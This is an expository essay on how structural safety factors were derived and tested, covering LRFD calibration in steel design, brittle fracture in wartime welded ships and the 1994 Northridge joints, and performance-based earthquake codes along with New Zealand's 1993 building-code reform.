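The formula doesn't determine what β should be. Ravindra and Galambos used a method called calibration: they calculated β for designs the profession already accepted, then chose factors that would reproduce it on average. Their work covered only steel, and engineers in concrete, timber and masonry were moving towards similar methods. If each group had set its own load factors, the designer of a building with concrete floors on a steel frame would have had to use two sets for the same loads.

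Ellingwood therefore invited Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell to the National Bureau of Standards, NIST's predecessor, in the summer of 1979. They collected statistics on loads and on the strength of each material, then calculated β for many kinds of member designed under the rules then in force. These are some of the values they found:

| Member | Main loads | β |
|---|---|---:|
| Steel beams | Dead and live | 2.5 |
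| Steel beams | Dead and snow | 2.9 |
| Steel columns | Dead and live | 2.8–3.1 |
| Reinforced concrete beams, bending | Dead and live | 2.8 |
| Concrete beams, shear, minimum reinforcement | Dead and live | 2.0 |
| Glued-laminated timber beams | Dead and live | 2.2–2.6 |
| Brick walls, inspected work | Dead and live | 7.4 |
| Brick walls, uninspected work | Dead and live | 4.7 |
| Concrete-block walls, inspected work | Dead and live | 6.2 |
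| Steel beams, Boston | Earthquake | 2.0 |
| Steel beams, Los Angeles | Earthquake | 1.5 |

Where wind was the main load, β fell to about 2. The masonry values are for walls loaded near the centre, and they fall to about 3 when the load is as far off centre as the rules allowed.

The group chose targets of 3.0 for dead load with live load or snow (a probability of about 1 in 740 over fifty years), 2.5 when wind was included (about 1 in 160) and 1.75 for earthquakes (about 1 in 25). For the gravity loads, the National Bureau of Standards relied on general professional agreement that existing designs were satisfactory. It also wanted the new rules to produce much the same buildings overall, because changes to codes have to be cautious.

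It had less reason to accept the low values for wind and earthquakes. A frame may be safer than the calculation shows, because the walls and cladding share the load and a weak member can pass some of it to a stronger neighbour. The study mentions these effects, but hadn't measured them. It kept the lower targets because buildings didn't seem to be having problems. It then told the profession that it should either show that wind and earthquake calculations were cautious, show that gravity designs were safer than they needed to be, explain why the two should differ, or raise the factors. (American earthquake rules have since adopted targets for the collapse of whole buildings.)

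The values also do not show how much reliability depends on the method of analysis. Galambos gives the example of a floor beam continuous over two spans of 28 feet. AISC's allowable stress rules required a beam weighing 62 pounds per foot, with a β of 5.6. Plastic design and LRFD both required only 50 pounds per foot, with a β of 3.5. (He appears to have used an average strength of 1.17 times nominal, though his statistics multiply to 1.11, which would make the indices about 5.3 and 3.2.) Much of the difference arises because the older method sized the beam for the peak moment over the middle support and took little account of how a yielding beam shifts load to the rest of its length. Engineers who kept the old factor of safety but adopted a better analysis could therefore have lost much of this reserve.

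### How the study chose 1.2 and 1.6

Once the group had its targets, a computer could find the ideal factors for any one combination of material and loads. But the ideal live load factor rose with the share of live load, and designers wanted one set of numbers for everything. The group looked for the set that came closest to the ideal strength on average, treating too much strength as just as bad as too little. It gave more weight to common mixtures of load, basing the weights on its own estimates rather than a survey of buildings.

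The best dead load factor was about 1.10, but the study used 1.2 because the profession seemed unlikely to accept so low a figure. Live load factors of 1.6 and 1.7 both worked, and the study used 1.6 because it left the materials committees more room in choosing φ. It rejected an earthquake load factor of 1.3, which would have matched wind, because earthquake loads vary much more, with a coefficient of variation above 1 compared with 0.3 to 0.4 for wind.

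Each materials committee then set its own φ. The values in AISC's draft gave a β of about 3 for members and 4 for bolts and welds, since designers had traditionally given connections a higher safety factor. Raising a connection's β by one costs little compared with the damage if it breaks, but the size of the difference was still a choice. According to the National Bureau of Standards, the earlier steel proposals arbitrarily set the target failure probability for connections two and a half orders of magnitude below that for members.

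The national load standard adopted the factors in 1982, and AISC published its first LRFD specification in 1986. Designers never had to calculate a probability, because they looked up φ and γ much as their predecessors had looked up 20,000 psi.

### What the probabilities mean

The study calls its failure probabilities "notional", meaning that they are useful for comparing designs but shouldn't be read as how often buildings fail. For example, the brick walls' β of 7.4, taken literally, means that about one wall in 15 trillion would fail in fifty years, but bricklayers make serious mistakes far more often than that. The calculation measures how much stronger the walls were than their loads, given the scatter in laboratory tests, and gives very little information about real collapses.

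Galambos attributes actual structural failures to errors and omissions. β leaves these out and includes only the natural variation in strengths and loads, so designers and builders need other controls against mistakes. By this account, natural variation rarely brings buildings down, perhaps because the factors control it well. The observed rate of collapses therefore can't confirm the calculated probabilities.

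"Failure" in these calculations also means only that one member reaches a limit, such as a beam bending permanently. The rest of the frame may still hold the beam up. ASPIRE (2008), a bridge magazine, reports calculated failure rates as high as 6 in 100 for members of some short-span bridges, which nobody considers unsafe. The target in the American bridge code also came from past practice, in which engineers had chosen the factors by judgment.

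The estimates of scatter were meant to cover uncertainty in the models as well as variation in the data, and they rested partly on judgment. Where data were scarce, a coefficient of variation could be estimated from the range in which experienced engineers expected 95% of values to lie. A range from 80% to 120% of the average gives a coefficient of 0.10. If the engineers were overconfident and the range should have been twice as wide, the correct coefficient would be 0.20 and the calculated β would be too high.

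Calibration gives some protection against this kind of error. Suppose a group underestimates the scatter in strength, so that every β it calculates is too high. It will find a high β for existing beams, adopt that as the target, and end up with new beams about as strong as the old ones. The errors in the two calculations largely cancel if the group uses the same statistics for both and the new beams resemble the old. They don't cancel for a new material or an unfamiliar structure, where there are no accepted designs to supply the target. The study therefore limited its load factors to buildings and similar structures, and excluded vehicle loads on bridges and pressure surges in reactor containments.

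Calibration can't show that the old level of safety was right, because it took that level from accepted practice and used mathematics to make it more uniform.

### How 1.67 came back

Many engineers kept using allowable stress design after 1986, and in 2005 AISC put both methods into one specification. The combined specification needed safety factors that agreed with LRFD. *Determination of Allowable Strength Design Safety Factors in the 2005 AISC Specification* (Duncan, Fenves and Iwankiw, 2006) gives the derivation.

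First they replace the separate factors on dead load (D) and live load (L) with one average factor, γ, so that 1.2D + 1.6L = γ(D + L). If the live load is three times the dead load, the left side is 1.2D + 4.8D = 6D and the right side is 4γD, so γ is 1.5. LRFD then requires φR<sub>n</sub> to be at least 1.5(D + L). Under allowable strength design, R<sub>n</sub> divided by the safety factor Ω must be at least D + L. The two rules agree if Ω = 1.5/φ, which is 1.67 for a φ of 0.90.

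AISC applied the same formula to each way a part can fail. The factor is 1.67 for a bar yielding in tension, 2.00 for a bar or bolt breaking (φ = 0.75), and 2.50 for concrete crushing under a column (φ = 0.60). The factor varies by failure mode, as in ASME's Division 2, and here the differences come from the scatter in strength, how much warning the committees expected before each failure, and how much damage they expected from it.

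After two decades of statistical work, the factor for a bar in tension was 1.67, within about 1% of the 1936 factor of 1.65, which engineers had chosen by judgment. This is poor evidence that the judgment was right, because the old factor was an input to the calculation. AISC had calibrated its first LRFD specification to its 1978 rules, also at a live load three times the dead load.

For beams the comparison is less direct, because the two factors refer to different strengths. The 1936 factor applied to the stress at which the outer surface of the beam first yields, and the 2005 factor applies to the moment at which the whole cross-section has yielded. For the 62-pound beam in Galambos's example, the moment at full yielding is about 13% higher than the moment at first yielding. The 2005 factor of 1.67 on full yielding is therefore equivalent to about 1.47 on first yielding, well below the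 1936 factor of 1.65.

### Did LRFD make beams less safe?

The engineer Frank Heger argued in *Public Safety* (1993) that AISC's 1986 factors significantly reduced the reliability of typical beams compared with the earlier allowable stress rules. He added that this contradicted AISC's commentary on the specification.

The worked beam supports part of his case. With live load at half the dead load, β falls from 3.3 to 2.6, and the calculated chance of failure rises about ninefold. Such beams are common. The National Bureau of Standards put the usual ratio of live to dead load for steel beams between 1 and 2, before applying the live-load reduction that codes allow for large floors because they are rarely fully loaded all at once. In Galambos's two-span example, the ratio is 0.87 before the reduction and about 0.52 after it. AISC matched the two methods at a ratio of 3, well above all of these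 values.

The fall could have been expected from the 1980 study, which describes its targets as slightly more cautious than existing practice where changing loads dominate, and less cautious where permanent load is a large part of the total.

Rosowsky, Hassan and Phani Kumar independently reviewed Heger's claims in *Calibration of Current Factors in LRFD for Steel* (1994). They found little consistency in the safety of the old allowable stress designs under different load combinations. The resistance factors for steel beams, by contrast, were based on a fairly consistent β of about 2.6. They accepted that engineers might need better ways to estimate dead load, but warned that arbitrarily raising the dead load factor could be too simple a remedy and make designs excessively cautious.

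This answers the charge that the factors were badly derived, but it doesn't fully answer Heger's complaint, because a consistent 2.6 is still lower than 3.3. It is also lower than the 3.0 that the 1980 study had set for gravity loads, though close to the 2.5 it had found in existing steel beams. The disagreement is over what counts as accepted practice. If the whole range from 2.3 to 3.3 was acceptable, a uniform value near the bottom is acceptable too, and the extra steel in beams with heavy dead loads was an unintended result of using one factor. But if the good record of steel buildings depended on those heavier beams, it is weaker evidence that beams at 2.6 are safe. Heger could raise this doubt without showing that any LRFD beam had failed, though twenty years of ordinary use would test it better than another calculation with the same formula.

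*Discussion* (1996), a comment on the independent review, cites a reply that Galambos had written to Heger. Galambos responded more fully in *Reliability of the Member Stability Criteria in the 2005 AISC Specification* (2006), which recalculated β from newer data.

The new data included more than 20,000 measurements of yield strength, mostly from mill reports. The steel had a specified yield strength of 50,000 psi and averaged 55,800 psi. Mills pull their samples faster than loads act on a building, which makes the steel appear stronger than it would be in a building, so Galambos reduced the average to 1.06 times the specified value. The old figure was 1.05, but the coefficient of variation had fallen from 0.10 to 0.06. Other researchers had reanalysed fifty years of tests on beams. With the new figures for rolled beams, β for the worked beam rises from 2.6 to 2.8. Galambos found that β was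 above about 2.5 over the usual range of loads, and concluded that the safety of steel beams had not changed significantly since 1986. He was checking a method he had helped to create, but the data came largely from other people and his calculation is easy to repeat.

Galambos also examined columns, for which AISC had lowered the margin because it had better information. The 1986 specification used one strength curve for every kind of steel column. Because real columns varied widely around that curve, AISC set φ at 0.85. By 2005 fabricators no longer welded columns from the type of plate that had produced the weakest ones, and stronger steel was standard. AISC could treat the remaining columns as a more uniform group, so it raised φ to 0.90. The lowest β Galambos found for columns was 2.6, the same as for beams.

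None of these checks covers mistakes by the designer, and the newer rules may have made mistakes harder to spot. An engineer checking a beam in 1936 had to compare one calculated stress with 20,000 psi. STRUCTURE magazine complains that codes now contain so many load combinations that designing even a small building without software is impractical. Less experienced engineers then find it harder to judge whether an answer makes sense.

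## Brittle fracture: a failure that stress factors did not cover

Boiler codes and steel-building specifications use safety factors to compare a calculated stress with the strength of a smooth bar pulled apart slowly in a laboratory. Cold steel with a notch or a poor weld can crack well below the stress those factors permit. Engineers learned this from cracks in the welded merchant ships of the Second World War, and again in 1994, when an earthquake in Los Angeles cracked beam joints that the building code had approved.

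### How a crack gets past the safety factor

Stress concentrates at the tip of a crack. In warm, tough steel, the metal at the tip yields, which blunts the crack and absorbs energy. In cold steel, the metal may split along planes in its crystals before it yields much, so the tip stays sharp and the crack keeps growing.

Engineers can now calculate when this happens with fracture mechanics, a theory they developed mostly after the war. A crack of length 2a through a wide plate starts to run when the stress reaches

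σ = K/√(πa)

The longest crack a steel plate can tolerate is proportional to (K/σ)², where K is the steel's fracture toughness and σ is the stress. Ultimate strength doesn't appear in the formula. Raising the factor of safety from 4 to 5 cuts the stress by a fifth, so the plate can tolerate a crack 56% longer. But the toughness of ordinary structural steel drops sharply in the cold, and if it halves, the tolerable crack is only a quarter as long.

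*Static Brittle-Fracture Initiation at Net Stress 40% of Yield* (Mylonas, Drucker and Brunton, 1958) reported brittle fractures that began under a steady load at 40% of the yield strength. For a steel with a yield strength of 38,000 psi and an ultimate strength of 70,000 psi, that would be 15,200 psi, less than the 17,500 psi that a factor of 4 permits. In a diagram by the metallurgist W. S. Pellini, the lowest stress at which a crack can spread is about 5,000 to 8,000 psi. Keeping the same steel below that limit would require a factor of roughly 9 to 14.

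A safety factor works only if the quantity it divides determines whether the failure happens. The same is true of an AI capability margin. Dividing a threshold of 50-hour tasks by 5 protects only if the danger depends on how long a task the model can complete.

### The welded ships

In January 1943 a welded tanker broke in two at its dock in Portland, Oregon, and in March another broke in two off New York. Williams and Ellinger (1949), in *Investigation of Fractured Steel Plates Removed from Welded Ships*, count at least 15 ships that broke in two or sank through structural failure between January 1942 and June 1947. They also report 132 major ship casualties and more than 1,300 less serious ones from November 1942 to March 1946. The failures continued after the war. The Ship Structure Committee, a joint body of American government agencies and the American Bureau of Shipping, examined the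 *Capitan* with the Argentine government's permission and found that its failure resembled others on American ships.

Officials and shipbuilders who examined the first two tankers traced both fractures to welded joints. The U.S. Navy Department's *Final report of a Board of investigation* (1947) covered design as well as construction methods. Williams and Ellinger, who tested broken plates at the National Bureau of Standards, thought that people often blamed welding for cracks that had started at sharp corners. Shipyards had to weld heavily at hatch corners, openings and the ends of stiffeners, where stress concentrates anyway. On one Liberty ship, a mass-produced cargo type, cracks had started at the corners of ladder openings cut by hand with a torch.

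Ships could crack without heavy loads. Some cracked in storms, but others cracked in calm water in port, and one cracked a minute after its launch. Most of the fractures began between 30 and 40°F (about −1 to 4°C). The highest temperature at which one definitely began was 56°F (13°C).

Most of the steel also met its specification. Buyers had required a tensile strength of 58,000 to 70,000 psi, a minimum yield point and a minimum stretch before breaking, and the broken plates would probably have passed tests for these properties. In June 1945 the Bureau reported that the tests were wholly inadequate for inspecting ship steel, because they did not show how the steel would behave with a notch in it.

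Shipyards began to limit the damage before anyone had a full explanation. In August 1943 the Bureau suggested building barriers into the hull to stop running cracks. The yards cut a long slot in the deck or the side and covered it with a riveted strap, so that a crack would stop at the gap. The straps worked very well. Williams and Ellinger inferred that the cracks had spread because the steel was sensitive to notches, not because the first broken members had left the rest of the ship too weak.

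### The Charpy test and its 15 foot-pounds

To measure this sensitivity, the Bureau used the Charpy test:

1. A technician cuts a small bar from the plate, about 10 mm square, and machines a V-shaped notch across one side.
2. The bar sits in a bath at the test temperature for at least 20 minutes.
3. The technician rests it on two supports and releases a pendulum, which hits the side opposite the notch at nearly 17 feet per second.
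4. The height of the pendulum's swing after the blow shows how much energy the bar absorbed in breaking. The unit is the foot-pound, the energy needed to lift one pound by one foot.

The Bureau usually broke four bars at each temperature and averaged the results. Tough steel absorbs a lot of energy as it breaks and brittle steel very little, and the same steel can be tough at one temperature and brittle at another. The Bureau also tested an anchor that had snapped during a storm. Its steel stretched by half its length before breaking in a tensile test, which is excellent, but notched bars cut from near the fracture absorbed only about 4 foot-pounds at 70°F.

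Williams and Ellinger compared ship plates in which a fracture had started with plates in which one had stopped. They defined a steel's transition temperature as the temperature at which the steel absorbed 15 foot-pounds of energy.

| Plate thickness | Energy absorbed at the failure temperature, fracture started here | Energy absorbed at the failure temperature, fracture stopped here | How much higher the transition temperature was where fractures started |
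|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ¾ inch or more | 7.0 ft-lb | 11.0 ft-lb | 27°F |
| Under ¾ inch | 5.9 ft-lb | 12.2 ft-lb | 59°F |

The figures are averages, and the groups overlap. But every plate in which a fracture started, except one cracked by an underwater explosion, had a transition temperature of at least 69°F, so the ships were operating in the range where these plates were brittle. In another ship, a crack began in a faulty weld between two plates and spread into the plate that absorbed 13.0 foot-pounds at that temperature. The other plate, which absorbed 25.4, did not break.

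Williams and Ellinger called 15 foot-pounds reasonable "based on experience in the field", and noted that the ASME boiler code already used it as a minimum. The ship plate data support that minimum and suggest that it was fairly cautious for these ships. In the main comparison, every plate in which a fracture started absorbed less than 12.2 foot-pounds at the temperature at which the ship failed. The plates that stopped a crack also averaged less than 15 foot-pounds, so the rule would have rejected some of them.

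Nobody derived the number from a theory of fracture. Pellini says the method rested "simply on correlations" between notched-bar results and the temperatures at which ships had or hadn't failed. An engineer in 1949 had no reliable way to turn a Charpy result into a permitted stress or crack length. The Charpy bar is the same size whether it comes from a thin plate or a thick one, and the pendulum loads it much faster than a wave loads a hull. The forces on the ships when they failed were also unknown.

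The Bureau looked for a simpler rule based on chemical composition but did not find one. Requiring at least 1.8 times as much manganese as carbon would have rejected 36 of the 72 plates it analysed, including 12 from the half with the lower transition temperatures. An imperfect test of something close to the actual failure was more useful than an exact measurement of composition.

### Toughness rules for pressure vessels

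ASME relied on the choice of material, not on stress calculations, to guard against brittle fracture, even in its 1968 rules for design by analysis. This worked because a steel supplier can test toughness without knowing where a crack will form or how long it will be.

An energy requirement means little unless it specifies a temperature, since most steels would pass if they were warm enough. The required energy also differed between codes. *Observations on Steel for RCN Tanker/Supply Ship (Provider)* (Bell, 1962) reports that Lloyd's Grade D ship steel had to average at least 35 foot-pounds over three bars at 32°F. It also reports 750 control tests of plate for that one ship.

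Later editions of Section VIII set toughness rules with a chart. ASME sorted steels into groups and drew a curve for each, showing the lowest metal temperature generally allowed without an impact test at each wall thickness. If a vessel's temperature is below the curve for its steel, the maker has to test the steel or choose a tougher one. The chart includes thickness because metal deep inside a thick wall can't yield as freely at the tip of a crack. Williams and Ellinger had found that thicker ship plates generally had higher transition temperatures.

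The designer still sets the wall thickness with a safety factor. The toughness rule limits the conditions in which that factor applies, much as Division 2's temperature limit prevented designers from using its lower factor for vessels hot enough to creep.

### The joint that the building code endorsed

Steel moment frames have stiff joints between beams and columns instead of diagonal braces, and they resist sideways forces by bending. Engineers expected that in a severe earthquake the beams would yield near the joints and absorb energy without breaking. Codes therefore let engineers design these frames for only a fraction of the force that an unyielding frame would have to resist. This reduction was justified only if the joints were ductile.

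The usual joint had welds at the beam's flanges (the flat plates at its top and bottom) and bolts through its web (the vertical plate between them). It was also the cheapest; a version with bolted flange plates cost about twice as much in 1986. Reis and Bonowitz's *State of the Art Report on Past Performance of Steel Moment-Frame Buildings* describes how the welded-flange joint became standard in California in the 1970s and entered the Uniform Building Code in 1988. An engineer who wanted a different joint had to design it for 125% of the beam's bending strength, a requirement that Structure magazine (2019) calls a "penalty factor."

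The earthquake struck Northridge, a district of Los Angeles, on 17 January 1994. Inspectors later found brittle fractures in buildings of one to 26 storeys, some 30 years old and some still under construction. Fractures usually began at the weld on the beam's bottom flange, and some started before the frame had yielded at all. They appeared even where the shaking was moderate. Many of the buildings looked undamaged until someone removed the fireproofing around the joints.

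A database from November 1999 lists 185 inspected buildings. Reis and Bonowitz report that half of all inspected frames had no damage to their connections, so around 90 had some. None collapsed, and only a handful lost much of their resistance to sideways loads. But repairs were expensive, and at least one owner found it more practical to demolish the building.

### What the tests had shown before 1994

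The code writers had relied on tests of more than a hundred joints over about thirty years. Researchers bent each specimen back and forth and measured its plastic rotation, the permanent angle through which it turned before breaking. By the late 1980s and early 1990s they wanted at least about 0.015 radians, just under one degree. Reis and Bonowitz went back over the results:

| Published | Specimens | Beam depth, inches | Result | What the researchers concluded |
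|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| 1969 | 24 | 8 | Most were ductile; some welds failed | Very reliable, but use caution with other sizes |
| 1972–73 | 8 | 18 and 24 | Four of five joints with bolted webs broke abruptly | Excellent ductility overall |
| 1985 | 8 | 18 | Six failed in a brittle manner | Adequate for a tower with 36-inch beams |
| 1987–88 | 18 | 18 and 21 | Of eight typical joints, four exceeded 0.01 radians | Erratic; weld quality matters |
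| 1993 | 8 | 21 and 24 | One reached 0.015 radians | Serious concern about the detail |

The last of these papers appeared a month before the earthquake. Until then, researchers had mostly blamed the brittle failures on poor workmanship. That could reasonably explain any one bad weld, but welders on building sites were making bad welds too. Egor Popov, the leading Californian researcher on these joints, said in 1997, "My flaw was that I wasn't sufficiently loudmouthed about how bad they were."

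The joints in real buildings had also come to differ from those tested in the laboratory. None of the tested beams was deeper than 24 inches or heavier than 76 pounds per foot, but many of the fractured ones were 30 or 36 inches deep and weighed up to 300 pounds per foot. To save labour, engineers had replaced many small moment joints with a few large ones. Welders had adopted a faster process, and half a century after the ship failures, the maker of its most common electrode did not guarantee any notch toughness. Steel mills were supplying beams much stronger than specified. The extra strength, which would have helped in a simple tension member, let these beams put more force on the welds before the beams yielded.

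Earlier earthquakes had given little warning, partly because few of these frames had experienced strong shaking. Structure magazine reports that engineers found a few fractures after earthquakes in 1971 and 1989 but didn't understand their significance or publicize them. The 1989 earthquake damaged connections in at least five buildings, and inspectors discovered most of that damage only when they went back after Northridge. Engineers had taken the absence of reported failures as evidence of good performance. The safety factor for steel beams also rested partly on a lack of complaints, but that was better evidence because beams carry ordinary loads every day, whereas a frame can go decades without a severe earthquake.

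### From a standard detail to a tested joint

Later in 1994, the publisher of the Uniform Building Code made an emergency change that withdrew the automatic approval of the standard joint. Engineers now had to support their designs with cyclic tests, in which a machine bends a joint back and forth. Three Californian engineering and research organisations formed the SAC Joint Venture, funded mostly by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), to find out what had gone wrong.

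SAC's second phase included more than 120 full-scale tests. It found that several weaknesses coincided in the old joint:

- The stress was highest where the beam met the column, which was also the weakest point.
- The welder had to stop and start at the beam's web, in the middle of the bottom weld, and often left defects there.
- A steel backing bar hid those defects, and ultrasonic inspection could not find them reliably.
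- The weld metal was brittle, and the surrounding steel prevented it from yielding.
- Holes cut to give the welder access concentrated the strain in the beam's flange.

No single safety factor on the weld would have corrected all of these. Reis and Bonowitz conclude that reliable joints required changes to design, materials, fabrication, erection and quality control. Later tests confirmed that tougher weld metal significantly improved even the old joint detail.

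Testing every new joint for every building would be expensive, so SAC also looked for designs that engineers could reuse. According to an abstract listed under *Seismic Design Guidelines and Provisions for Steel-Framed Buildings*, FEMA's criteria for new frames, which came out of this research, describe a set of prequalified connections and how to use them. The 1988 code had also treated its joint as adequate in advance, but the new approvals were based on tests of full-size specimens and a known level of rotation.

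A few successful tests still can't establish high reliability. If three specimens pass, the failure rate for such joints could still be as high as 63%, at the usual 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 passes in a row. Engineers also need to understand why a joint works to tell which differences between the specimen and the building matter. And the rule applied to new designs, but California's building boom of the early 1980s alone had already put tens of thousands of the old joints into service.

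### Whether the strength margins helped anyway

A defender of numeric margins can point out that no steel moment frame collapsed at Northridge. After the bottom of a joint cracked, the top flange and the web bolts could still carry some load, and undamaged joints carried the rest. Lower stress also lets a plate have a longer crack without fracturing, and at stresses below Pellini's limit a crack can't spread. Most of the ship casualties were also less serious. However, tough plates stopped many of those cracks, and it is unknown how many stopped because the stress was low.

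This reply is right that reserve strength saves lives when a part fails unexpectedly. But much of the reserve at Northridge came from having several load paths, which a safety factor on one member doesn't guarantee. In the 1980s, engineers were designing frames with fewer of those paths that still met every stress requirement. The good outcome at Northridge also doesn't show how much reserve was left for a longer or stronger earthquake.

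A higher factor could even have made the joint worse. The simplest way to meet it is to use a deeper beam. Roeder and Foutch compiled results from 91 comparable specimens in 1996 and found that deeper beams could bend less before the joint broke.

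## Performance-based codes: earthquake design and New Zealand's leaking houses

A performance-based code can set a target for the whole building instead of a strength for each beam and joint. American earthquake standards now state an acceptable chance of collapse. New Zealand went further in 1993 and wrote its entire building code as a set of required results, including keeping out water, but within a decade new houses there were rotting.

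### The parts of a performance-based code

New Zealand's code has 35 technical clauses, on subjects such as structure, durability, the spread of fire and external moisture. Hunn, Bond and Kernohan (2002), in *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings*, the official inquiry into the leaks, explain how it works. Each clause has an objective. For external moisture, it is to protect people from illness or injury that could result from water getting into the building. The owner may use any material or method that meets the clause's performance criteria, and can show this in two ways:

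- Follow an Approved Document from the national Building Industry Authority. This contains an "acceptable solution" (a ready-made prescriptive design), a "verification method" (a calculation or test), or both. Inspectors have to accept a building that follows it.
- Propose an "alternative solution". The owner has to demonstrate that it complies, and the local council or a private certifier must be "satisfied on reasonable grounds".

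A builder who uses a ready-made design relies on the committee's experience, much as an engineer does when looking up an allowable stress. An alternative solution may have no such experience behind it, so its safety depends on the owner's evidence and the reviewer's competence.

The American model building code also lets officials accept a design that is at least as safe as one that follows the prescriptive rules. *The Engineer's Dilemma* (Naser, 2025) suggests that engineers could use this route to justify designing with machine-learning models. Naser points out that even if a code set a minimum reliability index, engineers would still need a way to verify that the model met it.

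### From ground shaking to a chance of collapse

Most American engineers design for earthquakes with the prescriptive rules of ASCE 7, a load standard from the American Society of Civil Engineers. They don't have to calculate the chance of collapse, but the standard has a target for it. According to STRUCTURE magazine's *Thoughts on Building Seismic Performance Objectives*, the 2010 edition was the first to state one explicitly. The target was a chance of up to 10% that an ordinary building would partly or totally collapse in the strongest shaking the standard covers, and up to 6% or 3% for more important buildings. STRUCTURE magazine (2022) reports that the 2022 edition also has a target of a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years, or about 1 in 5,000 a year.

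The 1980 load study's earthquake target was a chance of about 1 in 25 over fifty years that a single member would reach its limit. ASCE 7 still bases its targets for loads other than earthquakes on the failure of any member, so its earthquake and wind targets aren't directly comparable.

Engineers need two curves to calculate the chance of collapse. A hazard curve gives how often the ground at a site shakes at least this hard. A fragility curve gives the chance that a building collapses at each strength of shaking. Speicher, Dukes and Wong (2020), in *Collapse Risk of Steel Special Moment Frames per FEMA P695*, write the fragility curve in a standard form:

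P(collapse at shaking x) = Φ(ln(x/θ)/ζ)

Here θ is the shaking at which the building has an even chance of collapsing, ζ measures the uncertainty, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ζ is 0.6, θ has to be about 2.2 times the strongest shaking considered to keep the chance of collapse in that shaking to 10%. If ζ is 0.4, θ only has to be about 1.7 times that shaking. The 10% target is therefore equivalent to a safety factor on shaking that increases with the uncertainty.

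The next table combines this fragility curve (ζ = 0.6) with an invented hazard curve, in which shaking at or above the strongest level considered, written as 1, occurs once in 2,200 years on average. Each doubling in strength makes the shaking four times rarer.

| Strength of shaking | Occurrences in 10,000 years | Average chance of collapse | Expected collapses in 10,000 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
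| Under 0.5 | Many | Under 1% | 0.08 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 13.6 | 3% | 0.40 |
| 1 to 2 | 3.4 | 21% | 0.73 |
| 2 to 3 | 0.6 | 56% | 0.36 |
| Over 3 | 0.5 | 87% | 0.44 |

The last column adds up to about 2 collapses in 10,000 years, or a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years. Three quarters of that risk comes from shaking stronger than the "strongest considered", so most of a building's collapse risk can remain even if it survives shaking at that level.

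ASCE does this calculation in reverse. It adjusts the design shaking at most American locations so that a building with a standard fragility curve has a 1% chance of collapse in 50 years, according to the help pages of the software company ideCAD. The accepted chances of collapse come from judgment. In its page on the 2010 edition, ideCAD calls the reliability values "notional" and says that neither experience nor in-depth analysis has validated them.

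### Buildings that met the rules and failed the check

ASCE also publishes a performance-based standard, ASCE 41, intended for assessing existing buildings, but some engineers began to design new ones with it. At a 2008 workshop, practitioners and researchers gave top priority to comparing such methods with the ordinary code. Harris and Speicher (2015), in *Assessment of First Generation Performance-Based Seismic Design Methods for New Steel Buildings*, report that the participants thought ASCE 41 was too cautious, but nobody had tested this systematically.

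Harris and Speicher, engineers at NIST, began a series of studies in which they designed 24 steel buildings on paper to ASCE 7 and then assessed them with ASCE 41. They used four kinds of frame and three heights, and designed each combination twice, once using a simple set of sideways forces and once using forces from an analysis of how the building would vibrate. If the two standards agreed, the buildings should have passed the ASCE 41 assessment.

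*The Long Road* (Speicher and Harris, 2021) reports results for six moment frames in the strongest shaking considered, using each of the four methods of analysis in ASCE 41. A frame fails if any of its joints or columns exceeds the limit for that part. All six frames failed under the simplest method, four under a linear analysis of vibration, three under a method that pushes a model of the frame sideways until it yields, and four under the most detailed method, which simulates the frame's movement through recorded earthquakes. The three kinds of braced frame showed similar trends.

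The result for the most detailed method was surprising. Engineers expect a crude calculation to be conservative because it leaves a lot out, and a more detailed one to need less conservatism. Speicher and Harris considered three explanations.

The earthquake records might have been too severe. A later study used records that better matched the site's hazard. The results improved, but some parts still failed.

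The limits for the parts might have been too strict. Engineers usually base them on cyclic tests, which move a part back and forth by steadily larger amounts. But in simulations of very strong shaking, a building tends to lean further and further to one side, and a joint can often bend much further in one direction than it can after repeated reversals.

The buildings might also have failed ASCE 41 because they were unsafe. To find out, Speicher, Dukes and Wong simulated each moment frame in 44 ground motions, increasing the shaking step by step. They counted a frame as collapsed when any storey had moved sideways by 7.5% of its height or the calculation broke down. They divided the shaking at which half of the motions caused collapse by the strongest shaking considered, then adjusted the ratio for the character of the motions. To meet the 10% target, a frame needed an adjusted ratio of at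 least 1.96.

| Frame | Forces used in design | Most detailed ASCE 41 check | Adjusted collapse ratio |
|---|---|---|---:|
| 4 storeys | Simple | Pass | 3.22 |
| 4 storeys | Vibration analysis | Fail | 2.51 |
| 8 storeys | Simple | Fail | 2.83 |
| 8 storeys | Vibration analysis | Fail | 1.97 |
| 16 storeys | Simple | Pass | 2.65 |
| 16 storeys | Vibration analysis | Fail | 2.11 |

All six met the target, including the four that had failed under ASCE 41. Speicher and colleagues concluded that ASCE 41 was too cautious and recommended reviewing its approach. When a standard is too cautious, owners may pay for strengthening they don't need, and engineers have less reason to use the method for new buildings.

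The conclusion is plausible, but the collapse study is also a calculation that rests on judgment. The required ratio of 1.96 comes from a total uncertainty of 0.53, which combines 0.40 for differences between earthquakes with 0.2 each for the design rules, the test data and the model. The researchers used 0.2 because they rated all three "good". If they had used 0.3 for each, the required ratio would have been about 2.3, and two of the six frames would have missed the target. The weakest frame also missed it when they used a simpler model of how its joints yield, though it would still have met the method's 20% limit for an individual building. Their main model collapsed at stronger shaking than the model used for the ASCE 41 check, so some of the disagreement between the two assessments comes from differences between the models.

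Comparison with real damage is stronger evidence. *ASCE/SEI 41 Assessment of Reinforced Concrete Buildings* (Cook, Sen and colleagues, 2023) applied ASCE 41's most detailed method to concrete buildings with known earthquake damage and found that it overestimated the damage in some cases. This agrees with the steel studies, and engineers can use such comparisons to identify which parts of the method to correct.

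New concrete designs have had similar trouble. *Evaluating the Consistency between Prescriptive and Performance-Based Seismic Design Approaches* (Sattar, 2018) assessed four- and eight-storey concrete frames designed to ASCE 7 and found that they might not meet ASCE 41, depending on which of its four methods the engineer used. *Assessment of a 12-story Code-Compliant Reinforced Concrete Special Moment Frame* (Buniya, Sattar and Barbosa, 2020) used two guidelines for tall buildings as well. In the strongest shaking considered, the building essentially met the limits on sway but was left leaning too far. This failure doesn't show that either method was wrong, because a building that stays up but remains crooked can meet a collapse target and still fail a stricter one.

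### New Zealand replaces its building rules

Before the reform, 19 New Zealand government departments administered building provisions under more than 30 Acts, and local bylaws differed around the country. Builders complained that prescriptive rules were expensive and kept them from using cheaper alternatives. Parliament passed the Building Act in 1991, and the performance-based code came into force on 1 January 1993. According to Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry*, the code was meant to improve the economy by making building more innovative and efficient.

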